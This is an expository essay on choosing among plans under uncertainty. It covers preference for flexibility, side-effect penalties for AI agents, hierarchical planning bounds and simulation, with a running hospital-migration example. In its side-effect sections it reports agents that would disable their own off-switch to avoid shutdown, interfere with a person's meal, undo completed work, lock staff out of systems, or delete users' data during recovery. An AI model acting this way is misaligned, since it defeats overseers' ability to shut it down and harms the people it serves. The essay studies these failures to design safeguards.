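*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies a person who first chooses a *menu*, meaning a set of options, and later picks one option from it. Suppose someone has to choose the menu now for a dinner several months away. If they know they will want fish, a menu with fish and steak is no better than one with only fish. If they prefer the menu with both to either dish alone, they must be unsure which they will want.

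Kreps made two main assumptions about such preferences. Adding options never makes a menu worse, and if some options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. He proved that a person with these preferences ranks menus as if by the formula

$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b, s)$$

Here $x$ is a menu, $b$ is an option on it, and $s$ is a *subjective state*, one way the person's later preferences might turn out. $U(b,s)$ is the value of option $b$ in that state. The person acts as if they will learn the state and then choose the best option on the menu. Kreps derives the states from the person's preferences over menus, so nobody has to specify them beforehand.

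For the hospital, suppose the new system is either sound, with probability 0.9, or flawed.

| Systems available later | New system sound | New system flawed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 10 | −30 | 6 |
| Old only | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 6 | 9.6 |

(Multiplying each value by the probability of its state gives Kreps's $U$.) Keeping both systems is worth 3.6 more than committing to either, so the hospital should keep both if the running costs are below 3.6. "Flawed" can cover any reason for wanting the old system back, including reasons nobody has thought of.

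The evaluator doesn't need an exact probability either. For any probability of a flaw from 0.02 to 0.2, keeping both systems is worth at least 0.72 more than the better of the two commitments, so running costs below 0.72 are justified.

But the calculation assumes that staff notice every flaw in time. If they notice only half, the option is worth 1.8. The calculation also assumes that the old system still works when they need it, which it won't if an attack on the hospital's network disables both systems.

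### Unforeseen events or uncertain tastes?

Kreps's states are hard to interpret as beliefs because different sets of states can fit the same preferences. Suppose there are three options and a person always prefers a menu with more of them. These preferences fit a set of three states in which a different option is best in each state and the other two are tied. They also fit a set of three states in which no options are tied.

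In 2001, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini removed most of this ambiguity in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* by adding lotteries to the menus, such as an even chance of two of the options. Some lotteries would be useful additions only if the person's later preferences had no ties, so the person's attitude to them shows which states fit. The states are then essentially unique, provided that the person will rank lotteries by expected value and doesn't care whether they can randomize among the items on a menu.

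Dekel and colleagues also allowed a larger menu to be worse than a smaller one. Commitment can be strategically useful, and extra options can be tempting or make a decision too complicated. The hospital might therefore close the old system if wards would otherwise keep putting off their training.

It is less clear whether any of this models unforeseen events. Kreps suggested in 1992 that it could, and Nehring (1999) also linked preference for flexibility to people's expectation that things they haven't foreseen may happen. The hospital only has to foresee that it might want the old system back, even if it never thinks of ransomware. But someone who can list every way their later preferences might turn out has already foreseen everything that matters to the choice. Dekel and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether their agent fails to foresee anything.

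Epstein, Marinacci and Seo objected in 2007 that people who know their picture of the future is incomplete will want to hedge, and may not have a single probability distribution over their later preferences. One of the alternatives they proposed applies maximin to menus, as Svetlova and van Elst explain. In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon show that if someone never considers a menu worse for having more options, their preferences are also consistent with extreme pessimism about their own future tastes.

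So a preference for flexibility doesn't reveal how likely a person thinks a surprise is. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, makes the related point that the earlier representations can't separate beliefs from tastes. In the hospital table, a flaw contributes −3 to the value of the new system, which could equally come from a probability of 0.2 and a value of −15. The evaluator has to get the probabilities from another source.

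### Penalizing lost possibilities

Designers of AI agents similarly can't list every side effect that an agent should avoid. For example, a reward for removing a computer virus doesn't penalize an agent for deleting other files along the way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward, based on how many situations its actions have put out of reach.

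Let $R(s;y)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if it needs some number of steps. If $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is a *baseline* state used for comparison, the *relative reachability* penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y} \max\bigl(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\bigr)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. This is the average loss of reachability over all states. A simpler penalty would ask only whether the agent can return to the baseline, but then breaking a hundred vases would count the same as breaking one.

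Krakovna and colleagues compared these penalties in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can't exactly undo pushing the box sideways, because it ends up on the other side of the box, but pushing the box into a corner rules out many more positions. The simpler penalty was at its maximum either way, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. With the relative reachability penalty, it pushed the box sideways.

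Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which measures the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which don't have to include what the designer really cares about. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only that goal. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's adjusted reward is

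$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an agent at the hospital earns 0.3 for freeing up storage. Its auxiliary goals are restoring last month's records and producing a monthly report, which have attainable values of 0.9 and 0.8 if it does nothing. Deleting the old database would change these values to 0.2 and 0.9. In absolute terms, the changes add up to 0.8, which is 0.47 of the original total of 1.7. If $\lambda$ is 0.67, the adjusted reward for deleting the database is about −0.02, so doing nothing is better. Moving the database to tape would free the same space but change only the value for restoring records, from 0.9 to 0.8, so its adjusted reward is about 0.26.

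The penalty counts the improvement in the monthly report as well as the loss, because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling its off-switch.

Turner and colleagues expected even random auxiliary goals to help, because the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes many different products harder to produce. Preserving the ability to achieve arbitrary goals may therefore also preserve the ability to achieve the right one.

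### The choice of baseline

If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent is penalized for every change, including those it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt to prevent the person from eating it, which would be irreversible.

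Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This baseline gave some agents a reason to undo their own good work. They earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke, then put it back on the belt because the vase would have broken if they had never acted.

Turner and colleagues instead compared each action with doing nothing at that step. This *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids both problems but can miss delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, and rewards are multiplied by 0.996 for each step of delay. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the agent can disable its off-switch now or one step later, the penalty for disabling it now is only 1, because the agent could still disable it after doing nothing for one step. The agent has to compare the results of several more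 steps of inaction to see that one path ends in shutdown.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if stopping halfway through the weekend switch would leave the hospital's records unusable, the agent isn't penalized for other actions that do the same. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm relative to a reference action, so it also depends on someone choosing a suitable reference.

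### Results from grid worlds to games

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, and it passed all five. Relative reachability passed three, and an agent with no penalty passed two. But the version of relative reachability they tested used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. They expected it to pass all five with their own design choices. AUP itself failed two of the tests when it used the starting state as its baseline. Five random auxiliary goals were enough for AUP to pass the test with the box.

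SafeLife was a much harder test. In this game, based on Conway's Game of Life, a small disturbance can spread across the grid. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then managed this in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into one number, and the goal was to make that number high. They measured side effects by the damage to green cells, which did not affect the task reward.

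| Task | Side effects, relative to the same agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | 75% | about the same |

These were good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, though the researchers tested the agents in their training environments. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. When they increased the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

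In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight while the agent runs. The weight rises after each violation and falls after each safe action, by amounts that depend on a target violation rate. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.1, a violation adds 0.09 and a safe action subtracts 0.01, so the weight is stable when one action in ten is a violation.

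In a grid where the risk of harming animals changed with the seasons, the adjustable version of AUP earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-weight version, at nearly the same rate of harm (about 23%). In one winter run, the fixed-weight agent waited for up to 33 steps in a row even though there were few animals to harm.

Overman and Bayati also tried the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games with moral choices. With a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game and from 30% to 8.2% in the other, while the reward fell by 9% and 24%. But in these games the penalty compared the scores that five language models gave each action, not the options that the action left open. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, so the method needed another model to identify violations first. They also say that the method is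 less suitable for very rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after something has gone wrong, which would be too late for the hospital because it will move its records only once.

### Checking whether an agent can undo an action

Some newer methods for agents that use software tools check more directly whether the agent could undo an action. *POLAR* (2026) gives a tool call the highest score if another call reverses it, a lower score if another call can only partly make up for it, and zero if it uses something up irreversibly or has effects outside the system. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this kind of check to relative reachability and to earlier work in which agents learned from the order of their observations which actions are irreversible.

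An agent may also make things worse while trying to recover. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) estimated that an agent's recovery caused lasting harm in 24.6% of runs in which its code had failed after making some of its changes. Most of the harmful recoveries repeated something the code had already done, while others deleted users' data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. If a quarter of the hospital's attempts to return to the old system left it as badly off as staying with a flawed new one, the value of keeping both would fall from 3.6 to 2.7.

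### When a good plan closes options

Some tasks require irreversible actions, as Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with breaking eggs to make an omelette. In their method, the agent still makes the omelette if the reward outweighs the penalty, but someone has to set the penalty's weight. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled the full weight, $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, finishing was still worth 0.33, but with $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished.

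A penalty can't replace the reward for the task. *RLVP* (2026) reports that the success rate of agents trained on a penalty alone fell to zero in every run. Penalizing gains as well as losses discourages improvements. If a new system helped staff with everything they do, attainable utility preservation (AUP) could penalize the agent for installing it.

The hospital should eventually turn the old system off, even though a check like POLAR's might give that step a score of zero. By the earlier calculation, if months of use without problems reduce the probability of a flaw to 0.01, keeping both systems is worth only 0.36, and the hospital should turn the old one off if running it any longer would cost more than that. AUP alone can't determine when to do this, because $\lambda$ doesn't fall as evidence accumulates that the new system works.

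### Whose options, and which goals

These penalties protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out about AUP and a related method. Suppose the hospital's agent has administrator rights and locks the nurses out of the old system. It can still restore any record itself, so its auxiliary goals may be as attainable as before and the penalty close to zero. The paper proposes first excluding actions that would harm the people affected, then letting the agent pursue its objective only among the rest. This addresses the problem, but it requires designers to define harm to those people, and a main attraction of the penalties was that designers wouldn't have to specify what counts as a side effect.

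The choice of auxiliary goals matters for similar reasons. If neither goal in the storage example had involved old records, the agent might have received almost no penalty for deleting the database. Relative reachability counts every state, so no one has to choose goals, but it needs the reachability of every state from every other. With 30 yes-or-no facts, that is about 10^18 pairs. It also gives every state the same importance, although the hospital cares much more about being able to recover an allergy record than an old screen layout. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

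An agent also has to estimate which options will remain, and a gap in its model can make an option look safer than it is. If the model leaves out ransomware, the agent may score a backup on the hospital's main network as highly as one that staff keep offline, even though an attack could destroy the networked backup along with the new system.

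## Bounds on abstract and incomplete plans

The hospital's managers can discuss plan A, the weekend switch, before anyone has chosen a conversion tool or drawn up a rota for Saturday night. An evaluator that required such details would have to work them out for every candidate, including the ones it later rejects. An evaluator can often avoid this work by calculating bounds on what a plan could achieve or cost, however the agent fills in the details.

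### High-level actions

A *high-level action* is a step that an agent can carry out in more than one way, such as "convert the records". Each way is a refinement of the step into more specific actions. Refinement ends with *primitive actions*, which the agent can perform directly. Long plans are hard to make without high-level actions. Wolfe points out in *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* that earning a doctorate may take millions of actions at the level of reading a word or striking a key.

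In 2007 Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed describing a high-level action by the set of states that at least one of its refinements can reach. They called this *angelic semantics*, because the agent can choose the refinement in its own interest. Finding the exact set can be as hard as making the detailed plan, so the planner uses two approximations. The *optimistic set* contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. The *pessimistic set* contains only reachable states, but may leave some out.

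Suppose the hospital has 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning, and plan A is to "convert the records" and then "test the system". Because of the network's speed, any conversion takes at least 20 hours, and a tool the hospital has already tried takes 35. Testing takes at least 10 hours, and a familiar routine takes 15. If these times are reliable, the optimistic set contains no state in which the work is finished before hour 30, and the pessimistic set contains one in which it is finished at hour 50.

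The deadline is hour 60, so the pessimistic set includes a state that meets the goal, and the planner can commit to plan A without choosing a tool. If the wards had to reopen by hour 24, even the optimistic set would contain no state that meets the goal, and the planner could reject every version of the plan at once. If the deadline were hour 40, the optimistic set would include a state that meets the goal but the pessimistic set would not, so the planner would have to refine a step. After committing to plan A, the planner can set a target for the end of each step, such as finishing the conversion by hour 35, and plan the steps separately.

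### Comparing ranges of cost

The same method can show which plan is cheaper. Suppose the cheapest refinement costs between 10 and 14 if the hospital does the conversion work itself, and between 15 and 22 if it hires the supplier. The planner can drop the supplier without refining either option, because the hospital can do the work for at most 14 and the supplier would cost at least 15. Some in-house refinements may cost 50, but they don't matter because the agent won't choose them.

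If the range for working in-house were 10 to 18, it would overlap with the supplier's, and either option could be cheaper. A common rule is to refine the plan with the smallest lower bound next, because no other plan can be proved cheapest while that one might still cost less. Here that is the in-house plan. The ranges for its steps then help the planner decide where to start:

| Step of the in-house plan | Lower bound | Upper bound |
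|---|---|---|
| Convert the records | 3 | 10 |
| Test the system | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 18 |

Refining the testing step couldn't settle the comparison, because even if testing cost exactly 7, the total could be anything from 10 to 17. Most of the uncertainty comes from the conversion step, so the planner refines that instead. Suppose it finds one tool that costs between 4 and 6 and another that costs between 9 and 10. With the first tool, the whole plan costs between 11 and 14, which is less than the supplier's 15. With the second, it costs at least 16. The planner can therefore drop both the supplier and the second tool without having planned the tests.

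### Choices that someone else makes

Counting only the best refinement is correct when the agent chooses the refinement, but not when chance or another person determines it. Suppose the first tool costs 4 if the data are clean and 12 if they have hidden faults, while the second costs 9 either way. An evaluator that treated the condition of the data as the agent's choice would estimate the conversion cost at 4, which nobody can guarantee. If the agent has to pick a tool before it learns whether the data are clean, the lowest cost it can guarantee is 9.

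For anything the agent doesn't control, the evaluator therefore has to assume the worst case, as maximin does, or take an average. If the data are clean with probability 0.9, the first tool is the better choice, with an average cost of 4.8. The order of events also matters. If the agent could inspect the data before choosing a tool, the average cost would fall to 4.5, because it would use the first tool on clean data and the second on faulty data. The opposite mistake, assuming the worst about the agent's own choices, would make almost every plan look bad, since nearly any plan can be carried out terribly.

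When outcomes depend on chance, the agent also has a reason to leave some details open. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, observes that people can be more confident that they can drive across town than that any particular route will get them there. Suppose each of two conversion tools works with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and there is time to try the second if the first fails. A plan that names one tool has a 0.8 chance of success, but the plan "convert the records" has a 0.96 chance because it lets the agent try both. An evaluator that required a detailed plan and scored it as though the agent could not change it would underestimate the hospital's chance of success.

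### How much work the bounds save

Wolfe, Marthi and Russell, in *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, measured the time saved by comparing four planners on tasks in which a robot moves objects to target areas. All four search for an optimal plan. LAMA uses no high-level actions. SAHTN uses them and splits the task into subproblems, but has no bounds to guide its search. AHA\* uses bounds but doesn't split the task, and DASH-A\* uses bounds and splits the task. The table gives the median time in seconds over five versions of each task.

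| Task | LAMA | SAHTN | AHA\* | DASH-A\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 3 objects | 382 | 657 | 51 | 8 |
| Grid, 4 objects | no result | no result | 258 | 22 |
| Robot arm, 3 objects | no result | 18 | 235 | 29 |

Splitting the task helps because the number of complete plans is the product of the number of options for each step. With 10 ways to carry out each of three steps, there are 1,000 combinations. If the states between the steps are fixed, the planner can solve each step separately and consider only 30 options.

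The robot arm task shows that poor bounds can make planning slower. Its lower bounds were far below the true costs, so they ruled out few plans, and AHA\* took 13 times as long as the planner without bounds. Wolfe and colleagues used only optimistic bounds in these tests, so the savings came from rejecting plans early. The tests did not measure how much a planner gains by committing to a plan early. Wolfe and colleagues left problems that involve chance or hidden facts for future work.

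### Which abstractions keep the best plan

DASH-A\* finds the best plan that its high-level actions allow, which may not be the best plan available. If the only listed ways to "convert the records" are two software tools, the planner cannot produce a plan that has someone retype a small database by hand, even when that plan would be better.

*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) identifies two conditions that prevent this. Every detailed plan that a high-level action covers must appear in at least one of its refinements, and the bounds must be true. A planner that meets both conditions discards a plan only when another is at least as good, so it eventually finds the best sequence of primitive actions. But it searches only the primitive actions it is given, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a method of conversion that nobody has thought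 of.

The bounds in these examples come from geometry. A robot crossing a room must travel at least the straight-line distance. If no shortest path in the room is more than 20% longer than the straight line, the shortest path between two points 10 metres apart is between 10 and 12 metres long. In a harder puzzle, the robot has to press switches to open the doors in its way. Six switches can be pressed in 720 orders. The planner calculates the smallest total length of links that connects all the switches, instead of checking every order. This total can't be longer than the shortest route through them.

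On a navigation problem with 10,000 sampled positions, ordinary search without abstraction took 42 seconds. The original angelic search took 160 seconds because it kept considering plans that went back and forth between neighbouring regions. The lower bound for such a detour can be zero, so the bounds never ruled these plans out. Vega-Brown and Roy postponed such plans until they led somewhere new. This cut the time to about 4 seconds, and the search still found the same optimal path.

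They also tested a version that accepts any plan costing at most $w$ times the minimum. With $w = 2.5$, it took 0.7 seconds and found a path that cost 6% more than the best one. With $w = 2$, a planner of this kind solved door puzzles with up to 32 doors and about 40 trillion states.

An abstract model can also fail by leaving out a fact that matters later. Suppose one conversion tool leaves the old database locked, but the hospital's model records only that the conversion is finished, not which tool did it. The result of "go back to the old system" then depends on an earlier step that the model omits. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* works out when a planner can drop facts or details of actions from a model without causing this problem.

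In robotics, the true lower bounds come from geometry. A hospital has a few such bounds, such as the speed of its network, but most of its estimates come from experience. If someone wrongly sets the minimum cost of using the supplier at 15 when a discount could reduce it to 9, the planner will reject the supplier and never examine the details that would have exposed the mistake.

### When the descriptions of actions are incomplete

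The evaluator may also know every step of a plan but not everything that the steps do. A planning program usually describes an action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold for it to work, and its *effects*, the facts that it changes. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, considered descriptions that are correct as far as they go but leave out some of both. They searched plans for four kinds of risk:

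- **Possible interference:** an action might undo something that a later step needs.
- **Unlisted precondition:** an action might need something that its description doesn't mention.
- **False precondition:** according to the model, an action's listed precondition won't hold when its turn comes.
- **Hypothesized effect:** the plan works only if an action has some effect that nobody has listed.

A plan that succeeds according to the model can have only the first two kinds. To find them, the program goes through the plan once, from the last step to the first, keeping a list of the facts that later steps need. At each action, it removes the facts that the action supplies. It then records a possible interference for every fact still on the list and one unlisted precondition for the action itself. Finally, it adds the action's preconditions to the list. The time this takes is proportional to the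 number of steps multiplied by the number of facts.

Experts can remove risks from the list by stating, for example, that an action's preconditions are complete or that the action never affects a certain fact. If an engineer confirms that testing the system cannot damage the backup, the program stops counting that risk.

Garland and Lesh proved that a plan with no risks cannot fail if it succeeds according to the model. They call a risk *critical* if it threatens a fact that the plan depends on and that has only one source. A critical risk means that some way of completing the descriptions would make the plan fail, not that the plan will fail. The safest rule is therefore to use risks only to break ties, choosing a plan with no risks over an equally good one with a critical risk. Under their other rules, the better plan is the one with fewer risks of each kind or with a lower weighted total.

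These rules sometimes favor a longer plan. If the hospital makes a backup on Friday and needs it on Sunday, any step in between could damage it. Making another backup just before the switch removes those risks, but the extra step may have an unlisted precondition. In a similar example by Garland and Lesh, the shorter plan has four possible unlisted preconditions and three possible interferences, while the longer one has five and one. The longer plan has the lower total if an interference counts for more than half as much as an unlisted precondition.

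Two case studies tested the method on artificial planning problems, with some preconditions and harmful effects hidden from the planner. The planner had to order seven actions in one study and choose between two alternatives at each of ten steps in the other.

| Choice | Success rate of all plans | Success rate of the 10% with the fewest risks |
|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | 76.7% | 87.6% |
| Alternative actions | 74.7% | 85.4% |

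Making just two plans and choosing the one with fewer risks raised the success rate from roughly 75% to 80%, a useful gain for a check that needs no probabilities and no information about what is missing. But Garland and Lesh had first tried standard planning problems, where even small omissions from the model made almost every plan fail. They then built problems in which 65% to 85% of plans would succeed, so the results apply to models that are already fairly good.

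Counting risks also ignores how likely or harmful each one is, so a plan with one very probable failure can look better than a plan with three unlikely ones. The method also checks only for omissions in the plan's own actions, so it would not flag an outside ransomware attack.

### Plans of different scope

The comparisons so far assume that the candidate plans are rival ways of doing the same job, and that nothing else the agent does affects them. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that real-world agents cannot rely on these assumptions, and that choosing the plan with the highest expected value is therefore a mistake.

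In one of his examples, an agent has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Its truck can carry both at once, but the load might damage the springs. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 10, delivering the silver is worth 6, each trip costs 1 and the expected damage from the double load is 3. Taking both in one trip is worth 12, compared with 9 for taking only the gold and 5 for taking only the silver. The double load has the highest expected value of the three plans, but the agent would do better to adopt the other two, which are worth 14 together.

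Adding "make two trips" to the list of plans creates a new problem, because if the evaluator may combine plans freely, every plan has a better rival. At the hospital, plan A is worth 6 and plan B, the ward-by-ward move, is worth 7.16. Suppose renegotiating the cleaning contract is worth 2. Combining it with plan A gives a plan worth 8, which beats plan B alone, but combining it with plan B gives one worth 9.16. Someone can always improve the best plan so far by adding another useful task, so an agent that may adopt only a plan no rival beats can never adopt one.

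A plan for the agent's entire future would avoid this problem, because nobody could add anything to it. But it would have to specify an action for every situation, and with only 300 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10^90 situations.

### Improving the whole set of plans

Pollock proposes judging a plan by what it adds to the agent's *master plan*, the combination of all the plans that the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. If $M$ is the master plan and $M \Delta C$ is the master plan after a change $C$, the value of the change is

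$$MEV(C, M) = EV(M \Delta C) - EV(M)$$

A change may add several plans and delete others. The agent should make the change if this number is positive, and replace it if a better one turns up later.

This can reverse the hospital's ranking. Suppose the hospital has already decided to close its old server room next month, which is worth 2. Plan A is compatible with the closure, so it adds its full 6. Plan B needs the old system for longer. If the hospital cancels the closure, plan B adds 7.16 − 2 = 5.16, so plan A is better. If the hospital instead postpones the closure, and doing it later is still worth 1, plan B adds 7.16 + 1 − 2 = 6.16 and is better again. *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans* (2001) also holds that an agent should judge a new option against the plans it already has.

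The master plan may be far too large to evaluate directly. An agent with 1,000 plans of 10 steps each has a master plan of 10,000 steps. Pollock therefore suggests evaluating it *defeasibly*, which means accepting a conclusion until there is a reason to give it up. The agent assumes that the master plan's value is the sum of its parts' values, then looks for exceptions. One plan may make a step of another less likely to work, increase the resources the other plan needs, or reduce the value of its goal, as when eating a dill pickle spoils a dish of vanilla ice cream. Two plans may also share a step, so that together they need fewer resources. When the agent finds an interaction, it evaluates the affected plans together and tries to repair them, for instance by changing their order.

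### How far the objection reaches

Pollock's argument against expected value is narrower than the title *Against Optimality* suggests. He accepts that expected values can rank plans in a small, well-defined problem, and his own method uses them to rank master plans. The contract example is a problem only because the evaluator adds the contract to one plan and not the other. If it adds the same extras to both, plan B stays 1.16 ahead as long as the extras don't interact with the migration. An evaluator can therefore rank plans A and B by expected value once it has checked for interactions such as the one involving the server room.

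An older proposal keeps the idea of an optimum but changes what the agent optimizes. *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision Theoretic Methods*, a 1977 Stanford dissertation, describes a system that starts with crude plans for a traveler and refines them, aiming to make the best use of the total effort of finding a plan and carrying it out. This gives the agent a reason to stop adding errands, but it has to estimate what further planning would achieve. Pollock has a similar concern. According to a review of his 2006 book *Thinking about Acting*, he asks how best to design agents with limited memory and calculating power, so he can't be faulted for giving up an ideal that they could never reach.

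An agent that improves its master plan one change at a time can miss a better plan that requires several changes at once. Suppose the agent has adopted the double load of gold and silver, worth 12. Replacing it with the gold trip alone reduces the total to 9, and replacing it with the silver trip alone reduces it to 5. The agent has to replace it with both trips at once to reach 14. Pollock's rule allows this but doesn't specify which groups of changes to try, and 300 possible changes can be combined in about 10^90 ways.

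Searching for interactions could also take a very long time. With 1,000 plans, there are 499,500 pairs to check and more than 166 million groups of three. Pollock expects that agents can search for the relevant interactions instead of checking every combination, but he admits that nobody yet knows whether they can do this efficiently. No search will find an interaction that depends on something nobody has thought of, such as an attack that disables both the hospital's new record system and its new telephones and does more harm than the sum of the two separate failures.

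## Simulating some futures instead of listing all of them

Bounding the value of an abstract plan requires knowing the best or worst result each step can produce. A simulator instead generates one possible future at a time. An evaluator can run a plan in the simulator many times, give each result a value and average the values, without listing the possible outcomes. Each run is called a *rollout*. In a rollout of plan A, the weekend switch, a simulator might draw at random how many records fail to convert, how fast the network runs and who calls in sick, and follow the plan through to Monday morning.

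### How many runs are enough

Suppose the evaluator scales the values so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1, and wants each plan's average to be within $e$ of its true expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that the average of $n$ independent runs misses by more than $e$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2ne^2)$. With $K$ plans, the chance that at least one average misses is at most $K$ times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable chance of failure, $d$, and solving for $n$ gives

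$$2K\exp(-2ne^2) = d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(2K/d)}{2e^2}$$

For two plans with $e = d = 0.05$, the formula gives 877 runs per plan. It doesn't include the number of states, so 877 runs are enough whether the migration has four possible histories or 10^20. The number of runs per plan grows slowly as plans are added, because $K$ is inside a logarithm, and 100 plans need 1,659 runs each. Reducing $e$ to 0.01 for two plans raises the requirement to 21,911 runs each.

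If every average is within $e$ of the true value, the plan with the highest average is at most $2e$ worse than the best one. That may not be good enough for the hospital. The values in its first table range from −30 to 10, so an error of 0.05 of that range is 2 points, while only 1.16 points separate plan A from plan B, the ward-by-ward move. To be confident of picking the better plan, the evaluator has to get the error below half that gap, which takes about 10,400 runs per plan. If the worst failure is worth −90, the range widens to 100 points and the evaluator needs about 65,000 runs per plan.

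The formula covers the worst case, and an evaluator often needs far fewer runs if both plans are tested under the same simulated conditions. If half the technicians are ill in one run of plan A, they are also ill in the matching run of plan B, so the effect of their absence largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Suppose each plan's results have a standard deviation of 10. With independent runs, the difference between two results has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200. If matching the conditions gives the results a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 200 − 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 20, and a tenth as many runs give the same precision.

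All these numbers describe the distance between the average and the *simulator's* expected value. If the simulator makes plan A fail 5% of the time and the true rate is 10%, a million runs will still give an estimate very close to 5%.

### Outcomes too rare to appear

Even a perfect simulator can mislead an evaluator about rare outcomes. Suppose that running two systems side by side carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of mixing up patients' identities throughout the hospital, with a value of −20,000. This lowers plan B's expected value by about 2, from 7.16 to 5.16, which makes plan A the better choice at 6. But the chance that 877 runs of plan B contain no mix-up is 0.9999^877, or about 92%, and in that case the evaluator will usually choose plan B. A single mix-up would lower the average by about 23 points and make plan B look far worse than it is.

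The formula still holds, but the values now span about 20,000 points. An error of 0.05, or 5% of that range, is about 1,000 points, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

An evaluator that knows the mix-up is possible can simulate the plan once with the mix-up forced to happen and many times without it. It then weights the result of the first run by 0.0001 and the average of the others by 0.9999, as in the Jeffrey–Bolker formula for coarse events. The probability has to come from another source, such as the supplier's records. Without forcing the mix-up, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Events that the simulator leaves out won't appear in any run.

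### Plans that react to events

If a plan is a written rule for reacting to events, rollouts work as before, because the simulator can follow the rule. A plan such as "run a trial conversion on Friday, then do whatever is best" is harder to evaluate, because the value of the trial depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, solved this with a method called *sparse sampling*. From the current state, the algorithm tries every available action and draws $C$ random next states for each. It does the same from each of those states, until it has looked $H$ steps ahead, and then works backwards. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) writes the calculation as

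$$\hat Q_d(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\hat V_{d-1}(s'_i), \qquad \hat V_d(s) = \max_a \hat Q_d(s,a)$$

Here $d$ is the number of steps left, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, the $s'_i$ are the sampled next states, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The value with no steps left is 0.

Suppose the simulator draws four results of the Friday trial, three clean and one faulty. After a clean trial, switching is worth 9 and postponing is worth 5. After a faulty one, switching is worth −10 and postponing is still worth 5. Running the trial and then choosing the better option is therefore worth (9 + 9 + 9 + 5) / 4 = 8. Switching regardless of the result would be worth only (9 + 9 + 9 − 10) / 4 = 4.25.

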